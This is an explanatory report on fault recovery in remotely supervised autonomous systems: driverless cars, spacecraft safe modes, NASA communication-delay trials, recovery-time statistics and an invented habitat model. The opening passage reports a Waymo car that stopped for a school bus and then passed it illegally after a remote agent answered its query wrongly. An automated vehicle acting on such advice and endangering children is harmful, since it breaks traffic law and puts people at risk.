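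An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and the agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

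The car had stopped correctly and was stationary when it sent a request for help, but the human's answer made it break the law. By the usual measures, the exchange might still look like a success because a person answered and the car moved again.

Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had sent an outdated picture, but neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas agents, and this one was in Michigan. The bus was stopped with its arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing. The NTSB's account doesn't explain what the agent saw or why they answered as they did.

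Markey's office also asked why the car followed the advice, which bears on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. The agent had supplied a fact that the car presumably could not determine on its own, so the car had little basis for rejecting the answer.

The incident is consistent with Waymo's claim that its system "can" reject suggestions, but it contradicts the broader assurance that a car will ignore bad advice. One case can't show how often cars follow bad advice, but it does suggest that the protection is weakest on the questions cars send to people, where the companies need it most.

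Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses before this. By the time Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In an earlier case described by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covers 3,067 vehicles and software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025. The Austin car presumably had the corrected software by January, but the correction couldn't prevent an agent from giving the car a wrong answer.

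Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car illegally passed another stopped Austin school bus on 25 March. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the January case, which its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists as ongoing. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or later.

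### Keeping operators ready

One remedy is to give people regular manual work. The best evidence for this is that students who kept carrying out repairs got better at controlling the oxygen, while those who handed repairs to the aid did not. This supports leaving part of every repair to a person. None of these experiments tested scheduled practice sessions over weeks or months.

Practice would take little of the operator's time at the habitat. The modules clear 1.5 faults an hour by themselves. If the operator repaired one in ten of these by hand, at 10 minutes each, this would add 1.5 minutes of work to the current 10 minutes an hour and provide 150 practice repairs in 1,000 hours. Those modules would wait for a person when they could have repaired themselves, so the operator should practise on faults that leave plenty of time for repair.

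Training can also include failures of the automation. In earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed an aid's wrong diagnosis, and people who had never experienced the aid failing were more likely to rely on it without checking. In their own second experiment, a failure affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct results did. A warning alone has less effect than experiencing a failure, since all 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had been warned.

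A summary at handover should help the operator work out more quickly what the machine has done. *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman, 2002) reports that showing information together on one display improved how people gathered it and what they decided. But 11 students had all the evidence in front of them and still followed the aid. A summary that opens with the machine's diagnosis could lead operators to do the same. It might be safer to show the readings and attempted repairs first, and to point out any reading that doesn't fit the diagnosis, though none of these experiments compared the two orders.

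Machines can also ask for help earlier, while the operator still has time to think. Most of the 27 people in the tunnel study preferred the robot to ask, and almost all said they would help if it did. But the robot never asked, so the study did not test whether requests improve performance. More requests also mean more waiting when many machines ask at once, and false alarms slowed people down in the maritime experiment.

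The Austin car asked early and safely, so better timing would not have helped it, but a second opinion might have. The system could require a second agent to confirm any answer that would let a car do something more dangerous than staying put, while a single "yes, it's a school bus" would be enough to keep the car still. This would add to the agents' workload and keep some cars waiting longer, and it would help less if both agents saw the same poor picture.

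## How remote systems recover after a failure

A remote system still needs time to recover after an operator sends the correct command. The module with the failed coolant pump took another 18 minutes to return to its normal temperature after the operator switched it to the spare.

### The stages of a recovery

It helps to divide a recovery into six stages, because machines handle some of them much better than others.

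| Stage | What has to happen | What machines can do | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that something is wrong | Compare readings with preset limits | Faults that no sensor measures |
| Isolation | Find the part that failed | Trace several readings back to a common cause | Faults with several possible causes |
| Safe state | Stop the harm from spreading | Switch to a mode that engineers prepared earlier | Deciding in advance which mode is safe |
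| Diagnosis | Work out why it failed and what will fix it | Match the fault to a known procedure | Faults nobody foresaw |
| Repair | Restore the lost function | Restart a unit, switch to a spare | Replacing or mending hardware |
| Return to service | Resume normal work | Run a start-up sequence | Judging whether the cause has gone |

The stages can overlap or change order. The engineers who rescued the rover Spirit sent it a command before they had finished the diagnosis, and a module that restarts its own pump may never enter a safe state.

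The simplest detection systems sound an alarm when a single reading leaves its permitted range. The alarm shows that something is wrong but not which part has failed. Newer software combines readings using a model of how the parts connect. For example, if one converter powers a fan and a lamp and both go dead, the converter has probably failed. If only the fan goes dead, the converter must be working, and the fault is in the fan or its cable. When the readings can't identify a single part, the software lists the parts that may have failed.

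Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a NASA system that monitored about 2,500 readings from the Orion spacecraft once a second, using a model that covered about 3,500 ways in which Orion could fail. A later version covered 5,000. Software is also well suited to repairs that consist only of commands. On the International Space Station, one operator action started a script that issued 59 commands to set up an equipment rack and checked 236 readings along the way. Three flight controllers had previously done this work.

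Frank also describes a test of NASA software built to run an uncrewed habitat through a simulated 55-minute eclipse, when the habitat had no solar power. The software monitored 208 readings and could detect and respond to 159 faults. Every five minutes, or whenever a fault occurred, it made a new plan for sharing out the power. The team tested it in eight scenarios, some without faults.

The figure of 159 counts the faults the engineers had thought of. It doesn't measure how often the software would clear a fault in service, because real faults may not be on the list. The closest thing to a success rate comes from a seven-month trial on the space station, in which astronauts used similar software to manage a water-quality analyser that ground staff normally looked after. The crew and the software together managed it successfully 88% of the time, but that figure is rough because the crews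 did this work only 22 times, and some of those involved laptops rather than the analyser.

### How long spacecraft stay in safe mode

Spacecraft have the best-documented safe state. When onboard software finds a serious anomaly, it puts the craft into safe mode. The craft then switches off everything non-essential and holds an attitude in which it generates more power than it uses, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019, *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*).

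In 2018, Travis Imken of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues published an analysis of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues fitted curves to this record. The average gap between safe modes was 245 days, but the gaps varied widely, and the fitted curve implies that half were shorter than about 150 days.

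Recovery took 56 hours on average. The curve that fitted best was a mixture of two groups:

chance of still being in safe mode after t hours = 0.05 × e^(−(t/221)^15.6) + 0.95 × e^(−(t/51.6)^1.29)

Ordinary recoveries, which have a weight of 0.95, averaged about 48 hours. A small cluster with a weight of 0.05 took around 220 hours, or just over nine days. After 72 hours, almost all of that cluster and about a fifth of the ordinary cases are still in safe mode, so roughly a quarter of all recoveries take more than three days.

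| Recovery from safe mode, from the fitted curve | Time |
|---|---|
| Median (half of recoveries are faster) | 41 hours |
| Mean | 56 hours |
| 95th percentile (19 out of 20 are faster) | About 190 hours |

A signal takes at most about 45 minutes to reach Mars and return, so most of the 56 hours must go on investigation, planning and waiting for the next chance to communicate. Ground stations listen to a distant craft only at scheduled times. For a planned Mars orbiter, Pujari and colleagues assumed one four-hour contact every three days. If the craft failed at a random moment, about a day and a half would pass on average before anyone on Earth found out. The team also allowed 12 hours for resuming normal operations afterwards.

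An outage lasts from the failure until normal work resumes, so it includes both of these delays. In 99.7% of a million simulated six-year missions, outages totaled less than about 82 days, or 3.7% of the mission. Pujari and colleagues suggest that more frequent contact or more onboard diagnosis could shorten outages. More frequent contact wouldn't require the craft to do anything new, but it would use more ground station time.

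The record is incomplete because the researchers couldn't find some recovery times and discarded Galileo's. They sometimes had to rely on subjective entries for when a craft entered or left safe mode, and they pooled very different spacecraft. One Mars mission averaged 76 hours per recovery, about a third longer than the overall mean. Mission designers still use the 2018 statistics. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) takes its probabilities of interruption from them.

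### When stopping is not safe

Safe mode protects a spacecraft but can endanger its mission. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) describes this risk for craft with weak, efficient engines that have to fire for long stretches. Safe mode turns the engines off, so a craft that enters it during a planned burn drifts off course. If the craft then misses a flyby or doesn't have enough fuel to correct its path, the mission may fail even though every part of the craft works again.

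For driverless cars, the dispute is about whether a stopped car is in a safe state. The industry's standard uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't finish its trip. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has pushed for four years for the standard to set a minimum for what qualifies, and his *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* applies the argument to the San Francisco blackout. He writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, while it waits for remote help arguably belongs at level 3 of the scale for automated driving, not level 4, because a level 4 car has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person. Smith says he doesn't know what Waymo's cars do while they wait, so his argument is about how to classify such a car and is not a finding about Waymo's software.

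He also raises the possibility that a car could reject everything its remote assistants suggest. Waymo later attributed the jams to a backlog of requests, so this probably wasn't the main cause. But the rule that stops a car from following a bad suggestion can also keep it in a bad place if its software judges every way out to be unsafe.

Aurora has a stricter policy for its driverless trucks, which must stay safe even when nobody answers their requests. Interiano says this applies when an answer is missing "for whatever reason", which covers both a broken link and a busy specialist. The truck's safety therefore doesn't depend on the length of the queue, a large advantage when many vehicles ask for help at once. But a truck on a long bridge or beside a blocked shoulder may have nowhere to pull over. A parked truck also has to get back on the road, so its recovery could take hours even though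 nobody was in danger.

An automatic shutdown that protects one part can endanger the rest of the system. In 2013, the pump in one of the space station's two main cooling loops shut down automatically because of a low temperature. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the other loop couldn't cool everything, so critical equipment was in danger of overheating while the pump stayed off.

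A stop is safe if the machine can stay there longer than help might take to arrive and nothing nearby needs it to move. A spacecraft pointed at the Sun can usually wait for days. A car stopped at an intersection may block an ambulance within minutes. At the invented habitat, a module can go only two hours without coolant, so "off" isn't a safe state for its pump.

### NASA's tests of recovery under delay

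Repairing the cooling loop took much longer than restarting it. A flight controller began restarting the pump at once, while others decided which equipment to switch off or move to backup cooling. Half an hour later, they realised that the loop was still too cold and began to test its flow valve. Engineers searched historical and manufacturing data that existed only on the ground. The investigation continued around the clock for 12 days and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

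Parisi and colleagues worked out how the first two hours would have gone on the way to Mars, with a communication delay of 20 minutes in each direction. The crew of four would have to sort through about 30 alarms. Two of them would restart the pump, one working and one checking, while the other two decided what to switch off. They would also have to test the valve themselves, because ground controllers wouldn't risk sending commands without knowing the current state of the spacecraft. With a long delay, the crew therefore has to handle the first hours of a recovery, but controllers on Earth can still do much of the slower, later diagnosis.

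The researchers used this and other incidents to estimate which jobs have to move as the delay grows.

| Round-trip delay | What the ground can no longer do well |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Pilot the craft |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Catch the crew's mistakes as they happen |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Make some of the most urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes | Manage the craft continuously and respond at once to unexpected faults |

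Even the communication delays expected on Moon missions could matter when a repair depends on conversation. During the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers believed a failing fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time, the crew had to start up the lunar module and save their navigation data, and the data transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure while talking the three astronauts through it, and the astronauts read back the steps and asked questions. NASA expects round-trip communication delays of 5 to 14 seconds on its next Moon missions. Parisi and colleagues think this exchange might have broken down with such delays.

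The researchers selected incidents in which quick help from the ground had mattered, but nobody acted out these scenarios. The researchers describe the effects of delays above three seconds as notional, so the table is a set of hypotheses for experiments to test.

*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes trials NASA ran in May and June 2012 in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Four crews of four took part, each led by an astronaut who had flown in space, with eight flight controllers supporting them. They worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities. In some runs the researchers jammed a water valve fully open after 30 minutes and cut off a power converter 45 minutes later. In others, a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

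The one-way delays ran from 1.2 to 300 seconds. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the shortest delays from those of training, so they compared only 50 and 300 seconds. At each of these two delays, the crews did five runs with the space station's current tools, which are voice calls, static documents and simple limit alarms. They then repeated the runs with text messages, electronic procedures that showed the ground which step the crew had reached, and software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended what to do.

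Without the tools, the crews' average workload rating rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale as the delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds. Ratings up to 3 count as satisfactory. With the tools, the rating stayed flat or fell slightly. The crews also found it easier to coordinate with the ground, and the two sides talked less. One crew member finished the recommended procedure before the ground confirmed it was the right one.

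The flight controllers benefited less. Their workload rose with delay whether or not they had the tools, although this effect fell just short of statistical significance. Some said the new screens gave them more to watch.

The delay and the tools made little difference to how much work the crews completed. Crews finished about one fewer activity with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay. Frank and colleagues suspect the crews had spare capacity and tried harder. Participants rated the simulation's realism 3.1 out of 5 and often said its systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's, so the trial probably understates the effect of delay.

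Practice could also explain part of the improvement with the tools, because every crew worked without them first and then repeated the same combination of delay and scenario type. The researchers left the analysis by scenario type for later, so the published results show that crews needed less effort with the tools, but not how much sooner they fixed the valve or the converter.

*A Simulation Based Investigation of High Latency Space Systems Operations*, by Li, Moore and colleagues, is a smaller study that recorded how time was spent during recovery. In 2016, five people living in the Aquarius undersea laboratory off Florida ran a simulated life-support system with a communication delay of 15 minutes each way. They were on the 21st mission of NEEMO, NASA's series of undersea rehearsals for spaceflight. On most days a researcher on shore inserted a fault, the crew heard an alarm and reported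 it, and people on shore sent back a procedure.

| Part of the recovery | Average time |
|---|---|
| The crew logs and reports the fault | 5.4 minutes |
| Messages travel between the crew and the shore | 36.0 minutes |
| The shore prepares its instructions, and other time | 7.2 minutes |
| The crew receives the instructions and gets started | 10.4 minutes |
| The crew carries out the repair | 10.4 minutes |
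| Total | 69.4 minutes |

The repair took 15% of the time and the delay took 52%. A crew that could act without asking would have saved at least the 36 minutes of signal time. But these crew members had only minimal training on the system, so they had to ask about every fault. A trained crew would presumably ask less often.

Real diagnosis would also take longer. Because of a staff shortage, the researcher who inserted the faults also played mission control, and so knew the answer before the crew called. Most importantly, the averages cover only five of the eight activities. Li and colleagues reasonably left out one that had no delay, but they also left out two in which the crew took a very long time to start work. Including those two would have raised the average.

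### Why average recovery time misleads

A few long recoveries can dominate an average. In the safe-mode record, the cluster of nine-day recoveries makes up about 5% of cases but a fifth of total recovery time. If a mission has one of these in a year with only two safe modes, its average recovery time for that year will be very high, whatever its engineers did.

Software companies have argued for years about mean time to recovery, because many of them judge their engineers by it. The best-known critique is Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report that Google published in 2021. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Davidovič used statistical analysis and Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random samples to show how much a result varies by chance. He concluded that the mean is poorly suited to making decisions or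 spotting trends in failures of these services.

Suppose the operator of the invented habitat handles 20 escalated faults in each of two consecutive periods, the recovery times are independent and exponentially distributed, and nothing about the system changes. The mean recovery time will still fall by a quarter or more nearly one time in five, by chance. A manager who had just bought a new diagnostic tool would probably attribute the drop to the tool.

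Real improvements are just as easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 25% cut in recovery time at the usual 5% significance threshold, the site would need about 190 faults before the change and 190 after. A 10% cut would need about 1,400 in each period. The habitat has 500 escalated faults in 1,000 hours, enough to detect the larger improvement fairly quickly. A spacecraft that enters safe mode every 245 days would need more than a century to collect 190 recoveries for just one of the two periods.

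The median is a better guide than the mean to the typical recovery time because a single nine-day recovery hardly changes it. It doesn't solve the problem of detecting change, though, as Courtney Nash, who studies reports of software failures, points out in a talk published by IT Revolution. If recovery times are exponentially distributed, the median and the 95th percentile each need about twice as many faults as the mean to reveal the same percentage improvement.

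Some engineers would stop using mean recovery time. In a 2025 conference talk, de Vesine and Luck argue that it produces spurious insights and perverse incentives when incidents are rare. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a personal analysis of the same question, argues that abandoning such measurements would be a mistake and that the useful question is how many incidents it takes to detect a change. This second view seems right. The mean is also the correct figure for calculating total downtime, which equals the number of faults multiplied by the mean. It can mislead when people use it to describe a typical recovery or to judge a small change.

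Percentiles suit planning better than averages. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) describes a spacecraft's recovery time by its 95th percentile, because the spacecraft has to keep its orbit through long interruptions as well as average ones. The paper assumes an exponential distribution, under which the mean is about a third of the 95th percentile. As with the habitat's repairs, this assumption means that an outage that has already lasted a long time has as much time left, on average, as a new one. The cluster of nine-day recoveries in the real record doesn't fit this assumption, so designers who need the exact distribution of the longest outages should be careful with it.

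A recovery that hasn't finished has no recovery time, so all these figures leave it out, even in the worst case, where a spacecraft never leaves safe mode. Pujari and colleagues treated every recovery time in their data as complete. Operators should therefore report the number of unresolved faults and how long each has been open, alongside the median, a high percentile and the number of cases.

### Recovery times at the habitat

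At the habitat, the wait and repair take an average of 5 + 10 = 15 minutes under direct control. Under delegated control, they take 4 + 20 = 24 minutes for an escalated fault, but only a quarter of faults reach the operator, so the mean for all faults is 6 minutes.

If faults are random and repair times are exponentially distributed, the total time from fault to repair is also exponentially distributed. Under direct control, the chance that a fault lasts longer than t minutes is e^(−t/15). Under delegated control, it is 0.25 × e^(−t/24) across all faults. The other figures in the table follow from these two formulas.

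| Recovery time in minutes | Direct control | Delegated control, all faults | Delegated control, escalated faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in 1,000 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Mean | 15 | 6 | 24 |
| Median | 10 | Almost 0 | 17 |
| 95th percentile | 45 | 39 | 72 |
| 99th percentile | 69 | 77 | 111 |

Delegated control recovers two and a half times as fast as direct control on average across all faults, but 60% slower on average for faults that a person handles. Even so, the modules are out of action for a total of 200 hours under delegated control and 500 under direct control, so the site gets much more use out of them.

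The mean recovery time for all faults can fall even if no fault is resolved faster. If the modules logged twice as many faults, and all the extra ones were trivial glitches that cleared themselves at once, the mean would drop from 6 minutes to 3, but escalated faults would take as long as before.

Unresolved faults matter most when recovery is going badly. In the dust storm that disabled the automatic repairs, an average recovery time calculated after eight hours would include the roughly 24 faults the operator had repaired but omit the six still waiting, some for nearly two hours.

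Even on an ordinary day, the median and the mean don't show how long the slowest faults last. Most faults end sooner under delegated control, but after about 55 minutes, more faults are still open under delegated control than under direct control. In 1,000 hours, about 12 faults last longer than 90 minutes under delegated control, compared with about 5 under direct control.

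## How many modules survive

At the invented habitat, the time to effect is two hours, so the site loses a module only if the response takes longer than that. Survival therefore depends on the few longest recoveries, and cutting a recovery from 20 minutes to 10 saves no modules.

### How long a fault can wait

Some faults leave hours for a response and others almost no time. Turyshev considers a computing cartridge in an orbital data centre that loses its coolant. The cartridge uses 5 kilowatts and weighs 25 kilograms, so it warms by about 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. He wants the hardware to cut the power within a few seconds, because moving the computing work elsewhere would take too long to protect the chips. Once the cartridge is off, it can presumably wait for a replacement.

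*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee et al., 2018) studies a spacecraft that waits in orbit around Mars while its crew works on the surface. For two to three weeks of the roughly 500-day stay at Mars, the Sun lies between Mars and Earth and blocks almost all communication. The spacecraft also loses contact with Earth for about an hour of each two-hour orbit.

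The NASA team used time to criticality, a measure close to time to effect. It starts at the first sign of a problem, so it leaves out the time a fault goes unnoticed. It ends when the problem would critically affect operations if no person responded. For each task on the craft, the team compared today's time to criticality, mostly on the International Space Station, with the time to criticality the Mars craft would need.

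| Task | Time to criticality today | Time the Mars craft needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing power | Milliseconds | Hours to years |
| Suppressing a fire | Seconds | Hours |
| Isolating a hull breach | Seconds | Hours |
| Controlling the craft's orientation | Seconds to minutes | Hours |
| Adjusting the cooling fluid | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Managing water | Minutes for a leak, weeks for poor quality | Hours for a leak, months for poor quality |

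The target is several hours because the crew on the surface can reach the craft only when its orbit brings it into range. The values for the Mars craft partly reflect experts' views of what is feasible, so they are goals rather than measurements.

Badger and colleagues found that time to criticality was one of the two main reasons the craft would need autonomy. The other was that people on Earth would know less about its condition, because data would arrive late and the link could carry little of it. The space station, by contrast, sends all its sensor data to the ground, where nearly all the analysis happens.

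Designers can extend the time before a fault must be dealt with. One method is safing, in which a system shuts down more of a damaged part to protect the critical ones. A power system might switch off less important equipment when its batteries weaken, or detect a loose connection before it causes a short circuit. An empty craft also tolerates some faults better than a crewed one, because no one aboard needs breathable air. But poor coordination between systems can shorten that time. Badger and colleagues give the example of a failed electronics box that sends a false reading and triggers an unnecessary emergency response.

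Delegating control can therefore save a module by letting the machine repair itself or by gaining time for a person to repair it. The habitat's modules can repair themselves but don't gain time. If an automatic repair fails, the operator receives the fault with the two-hour limit unchanged.

### Survival curves and units that are still working

The survival function, S(t), is the chance that a unit is still working after time t. The failure rate, h, is how quickly the units that are still working fail. If the rate is constant, the two are related by:

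S(t) = e^(−ht)

Turyshev assumes a failure rate of 0.12 a year for the computing cartridges. At that rate, 89% would survive the first year and 62% would survive four years.

Estimating survival from a real trial is harder because some units are still working when it ends. Researchers call these units censored, meaning that we know only that they lasted at least a certain time. The Kaplan–Meier method uses this partial information.

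| Module | What happened | Modules under observation just before | Estimated survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lost at 200 hours | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | Withdrawn in working order at 400 hours | 4 | 80% |
| C | Lost at 600 hours | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| D | Still working at 1,000 hours | 2 | 53% |
| E | Still working at 1,000 hours | 2 | 53% |

At each loss, the method multiplies the estimate by the share of modules under observation that survived it. Module B is included as a survivor at the first loss but left out at the second, because nobody knows whether it would have lasted 600 hours. Counting B as a survivor of the whole trial would give 60%, and counting it as a loss would give 40%.

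The estimate assumes that modules leave the trial for reasons unrelated to their condition. If the operator withdrew B because its pump was failing, the 53% estimate would be too high. The estimate is also very rough because it is based on only five modules. Its standard error is about 25 percentage points.

The trial can't give a median lifetime, because estimated survival never fell to half. *Use of survival analysis and simulation to improve maintenance planning* (2023) reports the same problem for measurement equipment on the Dutch electricity grid. Too few units had failed at three of the voltage levels studied, so the median came out as infinity.

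Real failure rates also change with age. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites Langer and Bouwmeester's database of 178 missions by CubeSats, small satellites built from standard cubes. They put survival at 75 to 87% right after deployment, 59 to 73% after 100 days and 48 to 65% after two years. The fitted curve implies that the failure rate on day 100 is about a tenth of that on day 1. If one control mode ran new satellites and another ran satellites that had already survived 100 days, the second would look much safer even if the modes were equally good.

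*PHOENIX* proposes onboard AI that predicts and repairs faults, and presents the early failures as preventable by such software. That seems optimistic for satellites that never work after deployment, since the software needs a working computer and power supply.

### Intact, safe or useful

A survival curve also depends on what counts as surviving. A module can be intact but unreachable, in a safe state waiting for help, or doing useful work. A controller that put every module into a safe state on the first day and left it there might achieve perfect survival but no useful work.

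*Starlink Constellation* (2026) applies the Kaplan–Meier method to SpaceX's internet satellites and estimates that about 83% survive to day 1,395. Planned removals from orbit begin to dominate after that day, so the later part of the curve mostly reflects the company's decisions to retire satellites. The analysis counts a satellite as surviving if it is still in orbit, which presumably includes any that have stopped working but stayed up.

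Turyshev prefers to measure an orbital data centre by its delivered capacity, the share of the planned computing power that users receive. His reference cluster has ten active 100-kilowatt nodes, each with 20 cartridges. He calculates lost capacity by multiplying how often each kind of failure happens by the share of the cluster it affects and by how long it lasts.

Suppose the cluster loses a node once every five years. If a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, the cluster loses about 1% of its capacity on average, far more than Turyshev's target of 0.01 to 0.05%. If a spare node already in orbit takes over within a day, the cluster loses the same number of nodes but only about 0.005% of its capacity.

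Turyshev also sets a target of a 1 to 3% chance of complete loss per node per year. At those rates, between 74% and 90% of nodes would survive ten years.

### Which repairs to automate

Turyshev expects most failures to be in parts that robots can replace in a standard way. The table gives selected figures for a cluster that delivers 1 megawatt.

| Part | Number installed | Failures per year | Robot time per replacement | Who would do the work |
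|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cartridge | 200 | 24 | 1 to 1.5 hours | Automatic changer or teleoperated robot |
| Storage module | 700 | 21 | 0.5 to 1 hour | Automatic changer or teleoperated robot |
| Transceiver (for data links) | 400 | 10 | 0.5 to 1 hour | Automatic changer or teleoperated robot |
| Pump | 40 | 1.6 | 4 to 8 hours | Teleoperated robot |
| Radiator panel | 100 | 0.1 | 8 to 20 hours | External arm or visiting spacecraft |
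| All 14 types of part | | 70.2 | | |

Cartridges, storage modules and transceivers account for 55 of the 70 failures, so automating their replacement would remove most of the interventions. Turyshev suggests using several robots with special tools for stuck connectors, unknown leaks and damaged cables, and astronauts if the robots fail.

Planned upgrades add another 323 to 349 replacements a year, bringing the total to about 400. If 1% of these robot operations still needed outside help after retries, a 1-megawatt cluster would have four such cases a year and a 1-gigawatt cluster 4,000. Turyshev wants the share to be no more than about 0.1% for the first cluster, and ideally 0.01%. These figures are design assumptions that nobody has tested in flight.

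### When damage spreads

In a real habitat, the power, cooling and air systems depend on each other, so losing one module can endanger the others. Counting modules one by one ignores this. *HabSim*, by Azimi, Lund and colleagues, describes a computer model of a lunar habitat built to study how damage spreads. The model simulates events such as fires, moonquakes, meteorite strikes and leaks, along with detection and repair. The user can also set the communication delay to ground control.

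Vaccino, Lund and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *HabSim*, simulated a plastic fire that started away from any equipment.

| Time since the fire began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | The air near the fire became too hot for a crew |
| 300 seconds | The cooling fan and compressor lost more of their efficiency |
| 550 seconds | The habitat detected the fire |
| 600 seconds | The batteries had lost 60% of their efficiency, and a repair agent began to put the fire out |
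| 650 seconds | The heat damaged the cooling system's condenser |
| 800 seconds | The batteries recovered |
| 1,400 seconds | All systems were back to normal |

The heat weakened the cooling system, which then needed more power as the batteries were failing. The solar and nuclear generators could still supply enough, so the habitat survived. Detection took 550 of the 600 seconds before firefighting began, so a faster repair agent would have saved little time. With a 20-minute round trip to Earth, as on the Mars link described earlier, a command sent as soon as controllers learned of the fire would have arrived after the simulated habitat had recovered. These times don't apply directly to a full-size habitat because the model is one-fifth scale.

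Vaccino and colleagues then simulated 100 fires, combining ten spread rates with ten detection times. They scored each one by its response margin:

response margin = 1 − (time to control the hazard / time until lasting damage)

In the invented module, the spare coolant pump started 42 minutes after the first one failed, and the module could last 120 minutes without cooling, so the margin was 1 − 42/120 = 0.65. The margin reaches zero when the response takes as long as the module can last.

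Vaccino and colleagues, however, treat every margin below 1 as a failure. By the formula, even a response that took half the available time would then fail. They probably chose this threshold because fires that never caused lasting damage scored 1, as there was no damage time to divide by. Failures began when detection took more than 470 seconds and the fire spread at 1.04 millimetres a second.

That threshold is uncertain because equipment in the model loses efficiency in sudden steps at fixed temperatures. The researchers say this makes the changes between states inaccurate, although the steady states are valid. They also didn't compare firefighting by a remote operator with firefighting by the habitat itself, although the model could support that comparison.

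Faults can spread through software as well. Turyshev recommends installing an update on a few nodes and checking for problems before installing it on the others. This limits how many nodes a faulty update can disable at once, though it doesn't make a faulty update less likely.

### Field records

No published field record seems to compare the survival of the same machines under direct and delegated control. The closest evidence is the contrast between the US Air Force's Predators, which pilots landed by hand, and the Army's drones, which landed themselves.

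In 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, blamed the Air Force's heavy losses partly on this choice. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that the service had lost a third of all the Predators it had bought. According to *no robot in the loop here* (2009), his spokesman said that 65 of the 195 aircraft had been lost in serious accidents, that 36% of those accidents involved human error, and that about 15% of "the total" happened during landing. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) reports that news outlets gave differing accounts of Young's remarks and that his staff later corrected them.

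If the 15% is a share of the 65 losses, automatic landing could have saved about ten aircraft at most. The spokesman linked many of the human errors to problems with the ground station, which automatic landing might not have fixed.

The Army reportedly lost fewer drones, but it flew different aircraft on different missions. Accident rates also usually fall as a type of aircraft gains flight hours. In *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) criticise an earlier comparison of the Predator, which had 14.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, and the U-2 spy plane, which had 3.0. During the period compared, the Predator fleet's total flight hours rose from about 17,000 to 141,000, while the U-2's rose from 387,000 to 452,000.

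Automatic landing also does not remove other causes of loss. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that accident rates for its two most popular drones rose between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, and that equipment failures cause most drone accidents.

Operators have still used survival estimates to make decisions about individual machines. *Risk analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* describes how researchers estimated the risk of losing Autosub3, a robot submarine, beneath an Antarctic glacier. They used a Kaplan–Meier curve based on distance travelled instead of time, drawing on 63 past faults and incidents, with experts judging the risk. Griffiths explains in *RESULTS OF EXPERT JUDGMENTS* that the estimate helped the team decide how far to monitor the submarine before sending it under the ice. Monitoring it first gives early faults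 a chance to appear while rescue is still possible. The estimate doesn't compare control modes.

### Losses at the habitat

In the invented habitat, the chance that a fault handled by the operator lasts longer than t hours is:

e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Here λ and μ are the arrival and service rates from the queueing formula.

| | Direct control | Delegated control |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reach the operator in 1,000 hours | 2,000 | 500 |
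| μ − λ | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Chance that one of these faults lasts more than two hours | 0.034% | 0.67% |
| Modules lost in 1,000 hours | About 0.7 | About 3.4 |
| Chance that a given module survives 1,000 hours | About 97% | About 85% |

Delegated control loses about five times as many modules, even though it needs a quarter as many interventions and has a shorter average recovery. Fewer faults reach the operator, but each one that does is 20 times as likely to last too long.

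The difference comes from the time the operator spends on escalated faults, which take 20 minutes on average instead of 10. If they averaged 10 minutes, delegated control would lose only about 0.01 modules in 1,000 hours. The longer average makes repairs much more likely to exceed the two-hour limit. About 0.25% of repairs do so when the average is 20 minutes, compared with 0.0006% when it is 10.

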